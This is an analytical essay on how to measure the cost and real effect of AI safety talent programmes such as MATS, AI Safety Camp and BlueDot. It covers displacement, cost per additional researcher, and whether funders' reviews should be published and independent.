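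About a fifth of the participants who competed for extra help got it. The help consisted of monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions and publicity. Here, clearing the cutoff raised the chance of getting the help by about 52 percentage points. The help made companies 21 percentage points more likely to raise money and roughly tripled the amount they raised. But only 59 companies received it, and leaving out a single company could push the funding result further from statistical significance. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.

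The Chilean companies got publicity along with the advice, and investors may have responded to the publicity, so the result can't show that mentors matter and stipends don't. It does suggest that a study of fellowships should examine each part separately where it can, for instance by comparing people who got a MATS extension with those who narrowly missed one.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee's experience with surveys applies more directly to fellowships. Only 9% of all applicants answered one survey, while 72% of participants answered another. A fellowship that emailed its rejected applicants would probably hear from few of them, and those few might be the ones who had done well. The researchers searched the web for every applicant instead.

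### Whether somebody else would have had the job

Even a perfect comparison of fellows and near misses could mislead, because it would not account for fellows displacing near misses from jobs. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 50. With it, employers prefer fellows, who get 65 jobs and leave 35 for the near misses. The comparison would show an effect of 30 percentage points, but the field would still have 100 people.

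Competition for jobs between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship is less of a worry in the American government study, because government employs so many people that a few hundred fellows barely change anyone else's chances. AI safety is small enough that the two groups can reach the final interview for the same job.

How often displacement happens depends on what the field is short of. Julian Hazell, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that important institutions "ruthlessly compete" for a small pool of qualified, productive people who know the field well. If he is right, an employer who doesn't get the fellow may leave the post empty, so there is little displacement. His employer was the main funder of these programmes, but people regularly asked him to suggest candidates, so he was in a good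 position to know.

Żurek's more recent review suggests the opposite for junior researchers, because it found too few people to supervise them. Both could be true, since the people Hazell describes already know the field well and many new fellows don't. Displacement is probably common in junior research posts and rare in senior ones.

Even when a fellow takes a job that someone else would have filled, the employer may gain a little. If METR would otherwise have hired a slightly weaker engineer, the fellowship has added the difference in ability between the two. A fellow who starts an organisation adds more because she creates jobs for other people, although the funder of those jobs may otherwise have spent the money on other safety work.

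Only employers can say what they would have done without the candidate they hired. 80,000 Hours came close to asking them when it noted that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. That shows 80,000 Hours introduced the candidate to the employer, but not who would have got the job instead or how good that person was.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person they chose had never applied. They might have taken the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. The answers would be most useful if somebody also checked where the runner-up was working a year later. A runner-up who had joined another safety organisation would still be in the field, but might have taken that job from someone else.

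## What each route costs per additional person, and how funders decide

A funder who wants a bigger field needs to know what a programme costs per additional person, which can be many times its cost per participant:

Cost per additional person = total cost ÷ [participants × (share in the field with the programme − share without it) × (1 − displacement)]

Displacement here is the share of the extra people who displace an equally good candidate.

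In an invented example, a programme spends $4 million on 100 people, and 80 of them end up in the field. If 20 of the 100 would have entered anyway, the programme added 60 people, at about $67,000 each. If 70 would have entered anyway, it added ten, at $400,000 each. If half of those ten displaced somebody, it added five, at $800,000 each.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional person, no displacement | Cost if half displace somebody |
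|---|---|---|
| 20% | $67,000 | $133,000 |
| 50% | $133,000 | $267,000 |
| 70% | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 75% | $800,000 | $1.6 million |

The programme could advertise the same budget and 80% placement rate in every row. Small errors in the estimated effect matter most near the bottom of the table, where a drop of five percentage points doubles the cost per additional person. A study of one cohort can't measure the effect nearly that precisely. If it found an effect of 10 points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 28, the cost could be as low as $143,000 per additional person, or the programme might have added nobody.

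The formula also leaves out the work gained when fellows start sooner. In the earlier example of 100 fellows, the field gained ten people and 80 years of work, including 30 years from fellows who started sooner. At $4 million, that is $400,000 per additional person, or $50,000 per additional year of work. A funder who thinks the next few years matter most might prefer the second figure.

### What MATS spends on each fellow

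MATS says on its Manifund page that it costs about $35,000 to put one fellow through the programme, not counting staff time. It also says that donations paid for 8.5 extra fellows in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, and that extra places in summer 2024 would cost $24,400 each. Extra fellows presumably cost less than the average because the programme already has an office and a curriculum.

The price of an extra place has since gone up. Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per fellow for summer 2025 and $40,800 for 2026. The stipend and computing budget that MATS advertised for summer 2026 account for $27,000 of the 2026 figure, leaving about $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and everything else.

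The $40,800 can't include the extension. If 75% of fellows continue for 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, their stipends alone come to between $35,000 and $69,000 for every person who starts the programme. Adding the main programme brings the total to roughly $75,000 to $110,000 per fellow, before computing and office space for the extension. In the most favourable case in the table, each additional person would then cost $126,000 to $183,000 instead of $67,000. Funders who credit MATS with what fellows achieve after the extension should also count the extension's cost, whoever pays it.

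Dividing one funder's grant by the number of fellows underestimates the cost per fellow. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records a grant of $3,382,029 for two programmes. That is about $21,000 per fellow if both had 80 fellows, the number MATS expected for the second, but MATS was also raising money from other sources.

Some costs don't appear in a funder's accounts. Mentors work at least an hour a week unpaid. If the engineer from the bank earned $130,000 a year, twelve weeks of unpaid leave would cost her $30,000 in salary, twice the summer stipend. Funders may also have to keep spending after she finishes. In MATS's 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing independent research, and many of them probably needed another grant to continue.

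### Cheaper programmes

The closest thing to a published cost per additional person comes from AI Safety Camp. The organisers' appeal for donations, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, cites a preliminary finding by Arb Research that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

Combined with Arb's estimate that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, this implies a cost of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, if we pair the low cost with the high share and the high cost with the low share. On these figures, the camp was roughly 25 to 30 times cheaper than MATS, though one former participant guessed about 50 times.

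The camp is cheap because it runs online and part-time, and its projects don't need established mentors. Anyone can apply to lead one with a written plan, and the organisers help them find a team. In AI Safety Camp's funding case for its eleventh edition, the organisers reported 405 applications for 32 projects in the tenth and thought they could run 40. But the $12,000–30,000 figure includes only the camp's funding. The organisers also wrote that their "personal runways" were running out, so they had probably been subsidising the camp by working for less than they could earn elsewhere.

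At $40,800 a place, MATS would cost more than $30,000 per additional researcher by this formula even if every fellow stayed in the field and none would have entered it without the programme. So the case for MATS has to be that its fellows do more valuable work or start sooner, neither of which the formula measures. The camp's organisers accept that their participants are less experienced on average, and point out that some go on to MATS.

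When somebody takes a BlueDot course, goes to AI Safety Camp and then gets into MATS, the field gains one person but funders pay for all three programmes, and each programme may report only its own cost.

The cost per additional person depends heavily on whom a programme counts, as BlueDot's 2022 course shows. According to BlueDot Impact, the course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342 places. The number of participants working on AI safety later rose by 105, which works out at about £1,400 per additional person. But 85 of those 105 had already said they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believed most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. Counting only those 20 raises the cost to about £7,500 each. Neither figure includes the cost of any later training.

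ML4Good's bootcamps cost about €30,000 each, mostly for staff, and take around 20 people, so a place costs about €1,500. If the organisation is right to run them largely for the best three participants, it pays about €10,000 for each of those three. ML4Good's impact assessment also gives a cost per outcome that includes overheads as well as the direct costs of a bootcamp. The assessment has no comparison group, so this figure is a cost per success rather than per additional person.

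ARENA argues that it is cheap for a technical programme because each extra participant costs it only travel and accommodation for four or five weeks. It also counts it as a benefit that participants can test whether the work suits them. One reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is an expensive way to discover that AI safety isn't for you, when a weekend hackathon might do. That seems right for a complete beginner, but someone who already likes the subject and wants to know whether she can do the engineering would learn little from a weekend.

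### An early attempt to count research instead of people

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to account for differences in how much people contribute. Its model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models robust against deliberate attacks. The model counts a professor's year as ten of these, and an engineer's or PhD student's year as a tenth of one.

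By that rule, the engineer would have to work for ten years to produce what a scientist produces in one. Safety organisations that struggle to find good engineers would probably disagree.

When the Center applied the method to events for professionals, it estimated 29,000 research years per $1 million for a $5,200 social event at a conference, and 390 for a $65,000 competition to detect hidden behaviour planted in models. By this estimate, the social event was about 75 times as cost-effective, presumably because the Center assumed that a few conversations would change the direction of some long careers. That could be true, but nobody had tracked the attendees afterwards to check.

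Readers had trouble tracing the model's assumptions. One asked how the Center had arrived at its ratings of participants' ability. Another found that the text mentioned a tenfold difference in ability, but the published code set every ability value to one. The model is now mainly of historical interest, though its method of adding up work over a whole career is still better than counting people on one date.

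### The three routes side by side

Consultancies and employers have published no cost per additional person, so any comparison with fellowships has to use invented numbers. In the earlier example, a firm that charged $1,000 a day gave up $40,000 in fees to train one auditor for forty days. MATS asks for almost the same amount for an extra fellow, but the firm then earns fees from the auditor's work.

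A short work trial looks much cheaper if every hire counts as an additional person. Suppose an employer pays five finalists $500 a day each for two days, and its staff spend 75 hours on the trial at $100 an hour. The trial costs $12,500 and produces one hire. But if only one in five such hires would otherwise have stayed outside the field, the cost per additional person is $62,500, even if all the rejected finalists who wanted safety work find it elsewhere.

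In the table, a dagger (†) marks cells that rest on reasoning alone.

| | Fellowship | Consultancy placement | Work trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Mostly philanthropic funders; mentors and fellows give up time or pay | Clients, with the firm covering training and gaps between projects; sometimes donors | The employer; candidates use up holiday or leave |
| Who bears the risk of a poor match? | The fellow, if she left a job, and the mentor, who loses months of help † | The firm, if she is on salary; the engineer, if it pays her by the project † | The employer in a two-day trial; the candidate in one long enough to make her resign † |
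| What limits growth? | Good mentors | Paying clients, and senior people to set the direction | Vacancies, and staff with time to host † |
| Whom does it suit? | People with some research experience who can live on a stipend † | Experienced engineers who need a salary † | People who can already do the job but can't show it on a CV † |
| What outcome evidence exists? | Alumni surveys and career tracing, with no published comparison group | Individual careers and a three-day test of eight firms; no retention figures | Offer rates from two organisations outside technical AI safety; no retention figures |

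The routes also differ in when the funder's money is at risk. A fellowship spends most of its budget before anyone knows whether the fellow will find a job. A grant to a consultancy could pay for training days only after the firm has a client for the engineer's next project, which would protect the funder but exclude firms with irregular work.

### How funders choose

*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call by Coefficient Giving's Effective Giving and Careers team for organisations that help people move into high-impact careers. The team received 474 applications, reviewed 111 more closely and awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations. It had expected to spend about $5 million and had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications.

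None of the 28 grants the team describes is specifically for AI safety. Thirteen support moves into any of the team's priority areas, while the other 15 focus on one or two areas, most often global health. The team judged the most common kinds of grant, to career advice and fellowship programmes in countries such as Sweden and Poland, by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget, a measure that would also suit AI safety programmes.

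The team also estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, or $72 billion for the full $13.1 million. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain, and most of the uncertainty probably comes from the value placed on a career change. The team can still rank applicants sensibly by career changes per dollar if it uses the same value for every applicant and they all count career changes the same way. Applicants don't seem to count them the same way, because the team found "a wide range" in how they monitor their outcomes. It is considering a project to set clearer standards.

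Earlier in the year, Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* said the same team had moved towards a broader view of impact, which includes influencing major funders and launching organisations that later raise large sums. Kidd makes a similar case for MATS by pointing to the founders among its alumni. Valuing this kind of impact is reasonable, but it gives a funder more room to approve a programme whose countable results are weak.

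Much less is public about how Coefficient Giving decides on the big AI safety programmes. Outsiders know about its unpublished reviews of MATS only through Kidd, who assumes that it also reviewed its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving takes MATS fellows into its own technical AI safety team, where MATS says they have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker. It therefore knows the programme's people well, but also benefits from the programme it is judging.

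Manifund does more of its work in public. It gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund and post their reasons. Manifund claims to publish more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. It also thinks early comments from Kidd and another regrantor helped the research group Timaeus raise more money elsewhere.

In one such post on Manifund, Kidd explains that he funded the whole of an Australian project partly because it was cheap, at $459 to $596 per participant. He also discloses that he is an unpaid adviser to the organiser's group. If one participant in 50 entered the field because of the project, each new entrant would have cost $23,000 to $30,000, about the same as at AI Safety Camp.

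Manifund has also tried to build a "GiveWell for AI safety", named after the charity evaluator that publishes the calculations behind its global health recommendations. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, started with videos because viewing figures are easy to get. They multiplied minutes watched by ratings for the audience, the clarity of the message and their own agreement with it, then divided by cost. They plan to compare MATS and other kinds of work later.

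Abramovitch and Austin counted unpaid work at the salary the person could have earned. That method would carry over well to fellowships, and for MATS it would mean putting a price on mentors' time. The ratings would be harder to transfer, since people who disagree about which research is useful would give the same fellow very different scores.

The first results also used data that one video maker disputed. He said his project had cost $8,000 rather than $24,000 and that the analysis had understated his viewing time about tenfold. With his numbers, his short videos scored 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. He had offered to help before publication and was annoyed that publication went ahead anyway.

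### Should the reviews be public and independent?

The argument under Thomas-Walters's audit began when Kidd wrote that an independent analysis isn't necessarily better than one by Coefficient Giving. He later said he would obviously prefer an analysis from a capable independent team, but doubted that such a team would be easy to hire. AI safety grantmakers are struggling to recruit, and he thinks Coefficient Giving already employs most of the best evaluators.

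More fundamentally, he argued that the usual skills of impact analysis aren't enough. Programmes ultimately aim to reduce a risk that nobody can observe directly, and the things an evaluator can count may mislead. For example, an outsider who counted papers on training models with human ratings would miss the dispute over whether that work has helped safety at all.

A commenter with a global health background replied that understanding AI safety and analyzing impact are different skills, and that few people in the field have trained in the second. A funder can write down its definition of a good outcome before the study starts, even if that definition is complicated. Another commenter distinguished choosing grants from measuring their effects. GiveWell decides whether to support the distribution of rehydration salts, but relies on specialists to measure what the distribution achieves.

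Each side is right about part of the job. Someone who knows nothing about alignment can count how many fellows and narrowly rejected applicants work at safety organisations three years later. Judging the value of their research takes expertise, and Coefficient Giving may well be the best available judge of that. Kidd's argument doesn't require the same people to do both.

Whether a review is published is a separate issue from whether it is independent. Someone at Manifund wished that Coefficient Giving would release its own rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Coefficient Giving's staff have presumably done these calculations already, so releasing them would cost far less than a new evaluation. Other donors could use the results, applicants could judge whether a programme was worth their time, and programmes could learn from one another.

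Because funders kept their reasons for turning down AI Safety Camp private, outsiders couldn't check their own explanations. Under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one commenter put the chance that funders had some good reason at more than 30%. A former participant who had given €5,000 replied that he had not been impressed by the funders' competence and didn't take their refusal as strong evidence. In the discussion of *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)*, somebody else blamed the camp's leadership. Praise can be just as hard to verify. The camp's later appeal quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calling it the gold standard "by all accounts", but he was reporting its reputation.

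The main argument against publishing is that it could make the reviews worse. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving might corrupt its process by revealing how it makes decisions. Applicants could tailor their proposals to the criteria, and grantmakers writing for the public might leave out frank doubts about a founder or a mentor. A wrong number from the field's largest funder could also do a small programme lasting damage, as the video maker's complaint suggests. But a programme can correct a mistake only if it sees the review. The video maker could correct the number because it was public, and the same is true of the reader who checked the Center for AI Safety's code.

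Coefficient Giving could avoid most of these problems by publishing the costs, outcome definitions, counts and assumptions while keeping its opinions of individuals private. Programmes could see a draft first and correct factual errors.

One commenter thought the debate was a distraction. He argued that programmes at this stage should assume they work and put the money into a good product manager with a short-term target, since the programmes "certainly aren't hurting anyone". But they use money and mentors' time that could go to other safety work. A manager with a short-term target such as placements would also have a strong incentive to admit people who were about to get a job anyway.

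An independent evaluator still needs a funder. Programmes that commission their own assessments can choose a friendly evaluator or withhold a bad result. AI Safety Camp published its assessment by Arb, but one of the camp's organisers advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt" because one person at Arb had taken part in early camps, though Arb had given the main job to someone with no connection to the camp. Kidd says he would fund a GiveWell for AI safety himself if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

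A funder could pay for the evaluation instead, and agree in advance that the evaluator will publish whatever it finds. Coefficient Giving already funds this kind of measurement outside AI safety. One of its 28 careers grants pays for an effort to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries.
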